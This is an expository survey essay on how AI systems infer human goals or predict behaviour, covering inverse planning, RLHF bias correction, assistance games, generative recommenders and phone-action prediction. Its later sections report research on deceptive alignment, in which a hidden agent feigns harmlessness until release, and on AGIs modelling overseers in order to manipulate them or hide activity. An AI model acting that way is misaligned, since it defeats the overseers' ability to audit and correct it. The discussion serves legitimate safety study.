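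A planner can also allow for people who don't look far ahead. Vikash Mansinghka, whose team builds such models, says in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do". His team found that limiting the planner in this way speeds up the inference and lets the program recognise what someone is trying to do even when their plan is too short-sighted to succeed.

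Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled drivers who don't notice everything on the road. Each simulated driver first selects a set of objects to attend to and then plans as if nothing else existed. A set's score is

score = value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the set + bias

and the driver selects a set with probability proportional to exp(score). The value is what the plan would achieve on the real road, including the objects the driver has ignored. The bias makes the driver more or less likely to notice a certain kind of object. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may tend to overlook ice.

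In one of their scenarios, a driver earns 100 points for reaching a destination and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. There are two patches of ice along the way, and on ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. A fully attentive driver steers around both patches. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first and avoids the second. A driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

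Standard IRL assumes that the driver sees the ice, so it has to attribute the behaviour to a liking for ice or to random error. Banerjee and his co-authors gave an IRL method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and patience. In a test with two patches of ice between traffic cones, the inattentive driver crossed each about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver crossed one and largely avoided the other, moved more erratically and sometimes missed the destination. With the wrong model of how the driver plans, the method could not reproduce the behaviour using any of the reward functions available to it.

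Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered biases about ice and cones well from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers. It did worse on parked cars, because they are so dangerous that drivers attend to them whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator, with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, the method needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate a driver's biases. But all the drivers were simulated using the researchers' model of attention, and the method was given their goals. The researchers leave the harder task of inferring real people's goals and biases together to future work.

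### Discounting biased feedback

RLHF normally uses the same β for every comparison, which treats all human judgements as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β for choices that look biased. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a woman who was a politically active student. Most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

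A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the response a person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Three suspicious choices can then count for less than one sound choice.

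Horter and her co-authors tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 types of bias. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these ratings with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time. With the adjusted β it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. The adjustment improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

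It is fairly safe to discount a wrong answer to the Linda problem because the problem has a right one, but there is no correct choice between clips and a lecture against which to check the viewer's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, and they defend the practice only for biases that psychologists have documented over many years. Moreover, lowering β only reduces the weight given to a choice. It could stop the viewer's late-night clicks from counting as evidence for clips, but it would not reveal that she wants lectures.

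### Assistance games

The methods described so far infer a person's values from records of behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the inference part of a game between a human and a robot, a type of problem that researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

which depends on the state s, the human's action, the robot's action and a set of parameters θ that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot has to learn about it from what the human does, while acting in the same world.

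Because the robot's reward depends on something it doesn't know, it can gain by finding out. Suppose an assistant gives a 60% probability to the viewer wanting the lecture tonight. A right guess earns a reward of 1, a wrong guess earns −1, and interrupting her with a question subtracts 0.1. Playing the lecture has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If she answers truthfully, asking first yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The assistant should therefore ask first unless it is more than 95% sure of its guess, in which case it should just play the video.

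The human has a reason to be informative too. Hadfield-Menell et al. proved that acting as one would alone is not always the best strategy in these games. A person may do better by accepting a lower reward now to show the robot what they want. The viewer might pick a lecture on a night when she is indifferent, to influence later recommendations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a faster way to solve the games that also works when the human is not fully rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human taught and the robot interpreted their actions as teaching.

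Real people may not teach so well. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the best teacher has to consider how the robot learns as well as how to do the task, and that many people may find it easier just to do the task. A robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for deliberate teaching will read too much into it.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human player starts building a house from a blueprint. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the blueprint. Each correct change earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1.

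The assistant represents the player's goal separately from choosing its own actions. A neural network estimates which type of block the player wants at each location and predicts the player's next move, and a search procedure uses both to plan the assistant's actions. In simulations, this assistant built about 27% of the house. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to learn prediction and action together, built 7% at best. A behaviour predictor that made the moves it expected from the human built about 2% in a similar test.

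Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, an expert human player 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper 1.7. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero could infer the mistake and remove the remaining misplaced blocks. The imitator was at a disadvantage because it had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from.

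Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated human to train AssistanceZero, and they compared eight candidates. Their results complicate the case for modelling people as goal-seekers. Two models that simply maximised reward predicted real players' moves poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real players finished 25%. Models that imitated recorded moves predicted much better but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning towards the goal predicted almost as well as the imitators, built at a human pace and produced the best assistants.

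Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive users, since the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants rather than on their feedback. This holds in their building game, where the training program has the blueprint and can score every block. For a language model, they suggest using written task descriptions as goals and having a second language model judge whether the assistant has achieved them. The incentive to deceive would then be removed only to the extent that the second model judges correctly.

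### Values about things people cannot observe

Most human goals are harder to write down than a blueprint. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values are about things in their own models of the world, most of which they never observe directly. A person may want strangers in another country to be happy, even though she will never find out whether they are.

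Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, but usually there is no coverage and the person doesn't notice the genocide. The AI concludes that people want to avoid news of genocide. It has learned which worlds look good to the person, even though the person cares about what actually happens in them.

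The same argument applies to a person with no biases. She picks the action with the highest expected value according to her beliefs, so her behaviour depends only on her estimates of the things she cares about. It doesn't show how much she values things her choices can't affect, or settle what a system should do when her beliefs are wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If a system adopts this person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but a more accurate model will contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost.

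If Wentworth is right, a system needs more than a list of scores for outcomes to represent what someone wants. It also needs to represent the concepts the person thinks in and have a way to match them to things in the world. The late-night viewer, for example, may want to understand history better, and "lecture watched" is only a rough stand-in for that. A model trained on human language probably learns many of these concepts in order to predict text. But knowing what she means by "understand" would not by itself give the system the objective of helping her understand.

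### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that anyone knows how to build the model of human error this approach needs. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

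A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything the person would do, including their mistakes. Making the model more accurate, the usual way to improve one, is therefore not enough for a system to do better than the person. The system also needs an error model, which identifies the parts of the behaviour to discard, and so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Error models that predict the same behaviour are equally accurate, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a version of this claim.

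Christiano also considers existing models of human error far too simple. Most of them add random noise to a rational agent, whereas human decisions come from a messy set of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He expects that fully describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as fully describing their behaviour. He thinks cognitive scientists might solve this problem, but are more likely to find that it was not well defined.

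The experiments in this section support his view in one respect, since in each one the researchers had a source other than behaviour for what people wanted. Agan's team used ratings, Banerjee's knew the drivers' rewards, Horter's had an answer key, and Laidlaw's had the blueprints. The experiments show that an error model can be useful once such a source exists, but none inferred both the goal and the mistakes from behaviour alone.

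Kleinberg and colleagues reply that an imperfect inversion can still be useful. Search engineers learned from eye-tracking studies that people click on the top results partly because they are at the top. Correcting for this improved the rankings, though nobody had a complete theory of what searchers want. Christiano accepts that simple error models can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. His objection concerns tasks like designing a city or running a company, where an AI would have to make better decisions than any available human expert.

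For the late-night viewer, a partial model may be enough. The service can ask her in the afternoon what she would like to see at night, compare her answer with her clicks, and let her correct its mistakes about her. This works only if she can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, which is much harder when the system recommends a plan for a city.

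## The case for predicting behaviour directly

A service can correct for the viewer's late-night impulse only if a designer has thought of late-night impulses. Advocates of direct prediction would rather not depend on designers' foresight. People act out of habit, tiredness, boredom, loyalty to friends and much else, and any theory short enough to write down leaves out most of these influences. The largest platforms record billions of actions a day. If tiredness produces a pattern in those records that helps predict the next action, a large enough model can learn to use the pattern without anyone having identified tiredness as the cause.

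Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments gave this view some support, since imitators predicted real players better than reward maximisers did. Recommender systems supply far more evidence. For about a decade, the big platforms fed their models thousands of hand-made features, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a given topic. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing such a model at Meta with one that uses the raw record of what each user saw and did. Hundreds of people had refined the older system over several years. In live tests, the new one raised the main engagement measure by 12.4% and the main consumption measure by 4.4%.

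When Meta's team removed the hand-made features from the older model, its prediction error rose from 0.4982 to 0.5053, on a scale where Meta treats a change of 0.001 as significant. The new model worked from the same raw records and had an error of 0.4845, so it had apparently learned most of what the features contributed, along with other useful patterns. Its accuracy also kept improving as the team increased its computing power about a thousandfold, while the older design levelled off. With little computing power, the older design with hand-made features could still be more accurate. A predictor may therefore learn whatever structure matters, but only if the organisation training it has enough data and hardware.

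### From a viewing history to a ranked page

A generative recommender treats a person's history as a sequence and generates the next item or action, much as a language model generates the next word. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression*, define the task as estimating

P(next item, next action | (i₁, a₁), (i₂, a₂), …, (i_t, a_t), u)

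where each i is an item, each a is what the user did with it, and u is the user. The late-night viewer's recent history might read: (clip, watched), (lecture, skipped), (clip, watched).

A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 word pieces, but a large platform may have billions of items and adds more every minute. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) addressed this by giving each item a code in several parts, so that a small vocabulary can identify every item in a huge catalogue. Their system, TIGER, starts from a product's title, price, brand and category. A language model turns this text into a vector, and a smaller network compresses the vector to 32 numbers. TIGER then finds the closest match in a codebook, a learned list of 256 reference vectors, and records the match's position in the list as the first part of the code. It subtracts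 the match from the compressed vector and looks up the remainder in a second codebook, then repeats the process with a third.

Suppose a lecture has the vector (0.9, 0.4) and the first codebook has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Entry 1 is closest, which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.4). If the second codebook contains (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.5), entry 2 is closest to that remainder, so the lecture's code is (1, 2). A similar lecture at (1.2, 0.1) would get the code (1, 1), while the code for a clip at (0.1, 1.1) would begin with 2. Items with similar descriptions therefore tend to share the first part of their codes, and what the network learns about one helps it predict the others. TIGER adds a final number to separate products whose codes would otherwise be identical.

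A transformer reads the codes of the person's past items in order and outputs a probability for each possible first part of the next code. Given a first part, it outputs probabilities for the second, and so on. For a lecture with the code (1, 2), if the transformer gives a probability of 0.5 to a first part of 1 and, given that, 0.4 to a second part of 2, the lecture's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

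To train the network, engineers run it on recorded histories, note the probability p it assigned to what each person did next, and adjust it to reduce −log p. This penalty is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. In the basic method, the network gets no other information about what people are like.

Generating items this way produces a list of candidates. To rank them, Zhai and his co-authors train a similar network to predict actions. They interleave items and actions in one long sequence and place a candidate at the end. The network then outputs the probability of each possible response, and the platform combines those probabilities into a score, as X does for its feed.

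Rajput and colleagues tested TIGER on three sets of Amazon product reviews. For beauty products, TIGER's first five suggestions included the next item a person reviewed 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the best earlier methods and 3.0% for TIGER with random codes in place of meaningful ones. TIGER can also suggest a product that nobody has bought yet, because each product's code comes from its description. But descriptions alone predict choices poorly. When Zhai and colleagues gave their network only the content of the items, its top 100 candidates included the right one 11.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the full version.

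Later systems predict more than the next item. In *From Tokens to Behaviors*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) forecast a sequence of future interactions, such as running shoes, then sports socks, then a water bottle. Suppose their model gives socks a 50% chance of coming next and shoes 35%. It passes its choice of socks to the following step along with a weighted summary of the alternatives, so shoes can still influence later predictions. If it passed on only the choice of socks, it might go on to predict more socks.

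In *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) predict which actions a viewer will take during a video and at what second. In their example, a football fan likes an interview at the moment the interviewee chooses Messi over Ronaldo. The other 80% of the video shows Ronaldo's highlights, so a recommender that records only a like for the whole video may suggest more Ronaldo. The timing suggests the like was for Messi. When critics object that behaviour is ambiguous, advocates of prediction can often respond by recording it in finer detail, without adding a theory of the person.

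### Gains in live tests

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with about 400 million daily users, has published more of these tests than most companies. Its older system passed videos through a series of models, each of which shortened the list. *OneRec* (2025) describes a single generative model that replaced the series in a trial. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts the new model's running cost at 10.6% of the older system's. Kuaishou then built *OneLoc* (2025) for local shops and services. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version with separate components for watching time, sharing and new videos, which Kuaishou tried on Kwai, its Brazilian app. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence model at LinkedIn.

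| System | What it replaced in the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | Kuaishou's multi-stage system | Total watch time +1.68% |
| *OneLoc* | Kuaishou's multi-stage system | Orders +17.9%, value of sales +21.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Kuaishou's existing prediction models | Watch time +0.34%, interaction rate +8.1% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | A version of OneRec with one component | Usage time per device +0.37% |
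| Xu and colleagues | LinkedIn's previous sequence model | Click-through rate +6.02%, conversions +4.45% |

These percentages are not comparable, because each company measured its own outcome against its own earlier system. Together, they are strong evidence that sequence models predict and attract responses better than the systems they replaced. LinkedIn's result is especially informative because its earlier model already processed users' histories as sequences.

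It's less clear how much of the gain comes from prediction itself. A second Kuaishou report, *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), tests the generative model with and without a reward model that chooses among the videos it generates. The generative model alone increased time spent in the app by 0.01% on the main feed and 0.06% on the Lite version, and the company counts only 0.1% or more as significant. With the reward model, the gains rose to 0.54% and 1.24%. Imitating people's past sequences therefore roughly matched the old system, and nearly all of the improvement came from optimising a score. Further training on preferred results also helped in the first OneRec trial, where it raised the gain in watch time from 1.21% to 1.68%.

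Accurate prediction can also have unintended side effects. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate test of OneRec's successor in which views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% on the main feed and 36.7% on Lite. A model that learns from past viewing may still favour what people have already watched, even though TIGER's codes should help new items. In the Brazilian version, designers had to explicitly add the goal of showing new videos, by giving them their own component and a guaranteed share of places. This raised the company's measure for new videos by 2.09%.

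Kuaishou has since added a slower stage in which a model reasons about what to recommend. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) covers a ten-day test on part of the app's local services and puts the gain at hundreds of millions of yuan in revenue a year, more than five times the computing cost. These companies aim to raise revenue, orders and watching time, none of which distinguishes viewers who are glad they kept watching from those who regret it.

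### Why user vectors came back

In principle, a generative recommender doesn't need a separate description of the person. Zhai and colleagues treat even slow-changing facts, such as a user's demographics and the creators they follow, as events in the input sequence. X's ranking model also works from the record of what the user has done.

In practice, few systems predict behaviour without any representation of the user. TIGER puts a user token at the start of each history, but it has only 2,000 such tokens, so many people in a large population would share each one. Li and his co-authors give their model the user's identity, gender and age. Fan and colleagues keep the user's identity as an input and compress the distant past into at most eight summaries, one for each category of item. They compress it because the computation needed to read a sequence grows with the square of its length.

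At LinkedIn, the same pressure led to something close to an explicit user model. Each request involves 500 to 1,200 candidates, and rereading the user's history for each one would waste most of the computing power. Xu and colleagues built a system in which an encoder reads the history, a fixed-size memory stores the result, and a third component compares each candidate with the memory. The system updates the memory when the user does something new and reuses it across candidates and requests, which cut serving costs by almost 80%. The team then trained other components to use the same memory for finding and ranking candidates. The memory therefore counts as an explicit user model, although people can't read it.

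DoorDash, an American delivery company, went further and turned a behaviour predictor into a source of user vectors. *PALATE* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor, a small transformer that reads up to 200 of a customer's past clicks or orders and forecasts the next few businesses the customer will choose. The engineers train it first on clicks, which are plentiful, and then on purchases. They then stop training it and, instead of its forecasts, use the vector of 256 numbers it computes at the last position in the sequence, just before forecasting. A daily job refreshes this vector for tens of millions of customers, and two separate systems use it to rank advertisements, one on the home page and one in search results.

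Adding the vector improved the offline results more than any other single change. It raised the rankers' accuracy by 0.59% on the home page and 0.57% in search. Adding a component that read the customer's raw history directly gained just 0.03% more on the home page, so the vector had already captured most of the useful information. In live tests, revenue rose by 0.79% and 0.94%, but DoorDash changed other parts of the rankers at the same time, so the increases can't be attributed to the vector alone.

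A result from DoorDash also casts doubt on the claim that a good enough predictor learns whatever matters. Most DoorDash customers reorder from a few favourites, so a model can forecast well by repeating their past orders. Adding a customer vector from a model trained in the ordinary way did not measurably improve the home page ranker. The vector that helped came from a model whose training gave nine times as much weight to businesses that were new to the customer. That model was 29.1% better at predicting new choices and 20.4% worse at predicting choices overall. Zhao and colleagues ran each version only once, but the gap is large. The model that was better at predicting choices overall produced a less useful representation of the customer, and people had to decide which part of the behaviour was worth learning.

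### Predicting a month of phone use

Recommenders have data on what people do on one platform. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict everything a person does on a phone. They prefer observation to self-report because observation captures "not what people say they do, but what they actually do".

The data came from an existing archive of screenshots. The 20 people selected had each used their phones for at least an hour every day during a month in 2021, which gave a sample of 1.9 million screenshots and 1,837 hours of use. A model that reads images and text turned the screenshots into 359,219 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. The actions included shopping, playing games, banking, sending messages and browsing social media.

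The predictor, LongNAP, sees a person's last 16 actions and has to forecast the next 8. It works in two phases:

- It writes a short note on what the person seems to be doing and uses the note as a search query. The search covers a library of its own earlier notes about the same person, along with the actions that prompted them.
- It then writes a second note that takes the search results into account, and predicts the next actions.

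In one of the paper's examples, a researcher has just received critical reviews of a paper. LongNAP first writes a generic note that the researcher may revise the paper. It then searches older notes and finds some recording that the researcher procrastinates over writing, prefers the messaging app Slack and delegates work. In a second note, it predicts that the researcher will message the co-authors to divide up the tasks, and it bases its forecast on that note.

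Training needs no human labels, because researchers can compare each forecast with what the person did. The program makes four attempts at each forecast. A language model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for similarity to the real actions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The note behind the best attempt goes into the library. Shaikh's team trained a separate LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data, used the third week to check progress and tested on the fourth.

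LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, while the same underlying model scored 0.21 when trained in the standard way to reproduce the recorded actions. The strongest alternative, Google's larger Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 0.27 when given relevant examples from the person's past. In a test on five of the users, LongNAP's score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 without the notes and to 0.32 without the search. A single LongNAP trained on ten people and tested on five others beat Gemini by 13%, so some of what it learned carries over to new people, but most of the advantage depends on data about the individual.

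A score of 0.5 means roughly that the forecast has the right activities but gets some details or their order wrong. By that standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's forecasts were well aligned with what the person did next. This rose to 25.9% in the tenth of cases where its repeated forecasts agreed most closely. When LongNAP made 20 attempts at each forecast, at least one was well aligned 36.3% of the time. These results are impressive given how many things a person might do next, but an assistant that acted on every forecast would be wrong about five times in six. Some people were much easier to predict than others. A person who used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys had one of the two highest scores, 0.46.

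The language model that scored the tests had also supplied the training rewards, so LongNAP may have learned partly to produce forecasts that this model scores highly. To check, two of the researchers compared 300 pairs of forecasts themselves. They preferred LongNAP's forecast in 79% of the pairs that included one, so bias in the model's scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

LongNAP is trained to predict a person's behaviour, but its design includes an explicit model of that person, in the form of notes that anyone can read. Nobody told it to record that someone procrastinates, but it kept notes of that kind because they improved its forecasts. This is the best evidence so far that a predictor will find the structure that matters, and it also suggests that a written account of the person contributes to successful prediction. But the training selects notes that help with forecasting,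 and Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether those notes give a person's real reasons.

### Is it safer to imitate people than to optimise for them?

Some alignment researchers favour prediction because a system that only does what a human would do is unlikely to do something catastrophic that no human has ever done. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, so this outcome becomes less likely as the imitation improves.

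Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term to maximise a reward. Engineers train such agents to be as competent as possible, and a sufficiently competent planner with almost any goal might find that controlling people and resources helps achieve it. Imitators are trained only to resemble people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators should restrict the planners without imposing the same rules on imitators.

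Most of their paper rebuts six arguments that advanced imitators would be dangerous anyway. Five of them, as Cohen and Hutter restate them, run as follows:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, suggested that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about. A component that makes those choices might seek control of the world to get more computing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that this component would only ever have seen its choices affect the calculation it is part of. The simplest account of its situation gives it no influence on the outside world.
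- Yudkowsky also pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out, and nothing connects the simulated planner's output to real actions.
- David Krueger argued that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule. The reply is that the data contradict it, since even the most careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure.
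- Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of text that continues a story about a superintelligence and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter note that a human author couldn't write a plan that would really work, so an accurate imitation of the author wouldn't contain one.
- Christiano considered a predictor that takes seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will slip in harmful errors. Cohen and Hutter say that any such explanation is more complicated than one that leaves the beings out.

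The sixth, deceptive alignment, is the hardest to dismiss. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019 for agents that learn from rewards, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators. Training might produce a network that contains an agent with its own goal. This agent would understand that training will alter it if it behaves differently from a human, so the network would look exactly like a harmless imitator until the developers released it, and then the agent would pursue its goal.

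Cohen and Hutter first reply that an imitator's data give the hidden agent no reason to believe that it exists in a lasting world, that training is changing it or that it will be released. This seems weaker for systems that imitate writing, because people have written a great deal about how engineers train and release language models. Their second reply is stronger. They argue that a network that imitates well must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and that the hidden agent only approves that part's answer. Training would therefore tend to put the agent's share of the network to better use, and the agent couldn't prevent it.

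They admit that this second reply isn't conclusive, since it depends on how engineers build the network and becomes more complicated if the agent and the imitating part overlap. The dispute is about what training does to parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour during training, and observing that behaviour can't settle it.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their argument covers only systems that purely imitate people, and a faithful imitator could still commit fraud or start wars, as people do. It doesn't cover OneRec with its reward model, X's feed with its weights or any assistant trained by RLHF. These systems may contain predictors, but they use scores to select what they produce, and a system that optimises people's responses may score higher by changing the people.

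### What the predictor leaves out

The training that makes predictors accurate also makes them predict people's mistakes. For the late-night viewer, a forecast of 0.8 for clips gives an average penalty of 0.50 an evening, the lowest possible if nothing else distinguishes the evenings. If the network shifted towards what she says she would rather do and gave clips a probability of 0.2, the penalty would rise to 1.33, and training would push the forecast back to 0.8.

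Zhai and colleagues hope that longer sequences will help. A model that reads years of history might connect a run of late nights with a later decision to leave the service, and a platform could use that connection to show less clickbait. This would catch only regrets that change what people eventually do, so a viewer who regrets the clips for years but keeps watching them would look satisfied.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. They suggest asking people about their values and using the answers to steer the predictions, which would bring back a separate account of what the person wants.

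SleepWalk, a simple assistant released by the same team, carries out the actions that LongNAP predicts. If a similar assistant served the late-night viewer and always took the most likely action, it would play clips on all ten evenings, including the two when she would have chosen the lecture.

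## The case for keeping models of people out of AI systems

An assistant that corrects for the viewer's late-night impulse needs an accurate account of her weaknesses, and one that acts on forecasts needs to know what she will do next. Either kind of information could also help a system exploit her. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 article by the alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, calls for more research on systems that work without such information.

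Their concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. They define a human model broadly enough to include a cognitive model of the viewer, her taste vector and a network that only forecasts her clicks, so their argument applies both to researchers who want to model people's goals and to those who only want to predict behaviour.

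### Why approval can stop being evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who want an AGI to design the public transport for a new city. The engineers aren't certain the AGI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from made-up cities, some quite strange. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The engineers must then decide whether to run the AGI on the real city and build what it proposes.

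Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the decision to use an AGI's transit system design should depend partly on whether the AGI models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AGI had no way to aim at looking good. If it does, the design may suit the reviewers' tastes better than the passengers' needs, and the engineers have only human judgement to test it with. A bad design that looks good may also be easier for the AGI to find than a good one.

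Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose half of an AGI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AGI has no model of the reviewers, they also approve 20% of the bad ones by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives

P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Now suppose a second AGI has learned what reviewers like, and 80% of its bad designs pass:

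P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

Approval raises the engineers' confidence from 50% to 82% in the first case, but only to 53% in the second. If good and bad designs passed equally often, approval would be no evidence that a design is good.

A model of people might also improve the designs, since good transport depends on where people want to go. In this example, the second AGI would have to produce good designs 80% of the time, instead of 50%, for its approved designs to be as trustworthy as the first AGI's.

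Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when an AGI models the people who judge its work, their judgment is no longer an independent audit. This is a case of Goodhart's law, and they compare such an AGI to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

Leaving out the human model doesn't fully solve the problem. When reviewers reject a design, engineers will change the AGI and try again, and after enough rounds they may be left with an AGI whose mistakes the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than it would be with a human model, because it acts only when engineers revise the AGI. An AGI that models its reviewers can favour designs that please them throughout its search.

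The argument is strongest where human judgement is the only test. Planners can measure travel times and breakdowns on a trial line, and those measurements stay reliable however well the AGI understands its reviewers. It's much harder to measure whether a new city will be pleasant to live in.

### Bugs, manipulation and simulated minds

The essay also argues that human models make the worst accidents more severe. Suppose engineers intend an AGI to do a limited task, but a programming error leaves it pursuing some objective without limit. An AGI whose objective is only to solve puzzles might still cause a disaster, but it would not be aiming at human suffering. If the objective refers to what people value and the error reverses its sign, the AGI would pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

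OpenAI had a small accident of this kind when it trained its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so with the sign reversed, the model learned to write only that, in natural language. The reward came from people's judgements, which is why the model could find the worst output so precisely.

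If an AGI cares about human values, outsiders could also try to extract concessions from it by threatening to harm the things people value.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. An AGI with a good psychological model could work out which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss, which would help it hide its activities or break into secure systems. They consider modelling people "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that does one needs little change to do the other. The essay offers no experiments on this, though researchers have since tested for manipulation in recommenders and assistants. The amount of change needed must also vary between systems. A network that forecasts passenger numbers models people in a sense, but to manipulate them it would need a different objective and some way to influence them.

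The last two reasons apply mainly to very detailed models. A simulation of a person might have the traits that make people matter morally, perhaps including the ability to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such simulations "mind crime". A system that searches for good ways to predict goal-seeking people might also create an internal component that pursues goals its designers did not choose. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people increases this second risk only slightly.

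### Shah's objections

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it's hard to see what to do with an AGI that has no model of people. It might prove theorems or manufacture objects atom by atom, but someone would still have to use those abilities to make the future better. Designers who write an objective by hand usually leave out things they care about, which is why so many researchers want systems to learn objectives from people. Some information about people would reach the system anyway, since a transport network is for human passengers and even puzzles contain clues about their designers.

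*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was one the essay had left out. Overseers may one day be able to look inside an AGI and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. That would be enough to enforce a ban on all thinking about people, but if some were allowed, overseers would have to tell honest reasoning about people from manipulation, and Garrabrant saw no hope of doing that reliably.

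Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. His main objection was that keeping information about people out of an AGI would also keep out a valuable kind of supervision, human feedback on its reasoning. Feedback on results can be almost free of information about people, as when a program checks the answer to an equation. But feedback on reasoning comes from human overseers, and an AGI that learns to satisfy them will learn about them. Without that feedback, the AGI might reach the right answers through reasoning that nobody understands or would accept.

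Garrabrant saw the same leak of information as a drawback of oversight, and Shah said he had underestimated it before they talked. They agreed that the size of the drawback depends on the task. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, but by perhaps only 1% in a sales or marketing system, which has to model people anyway.

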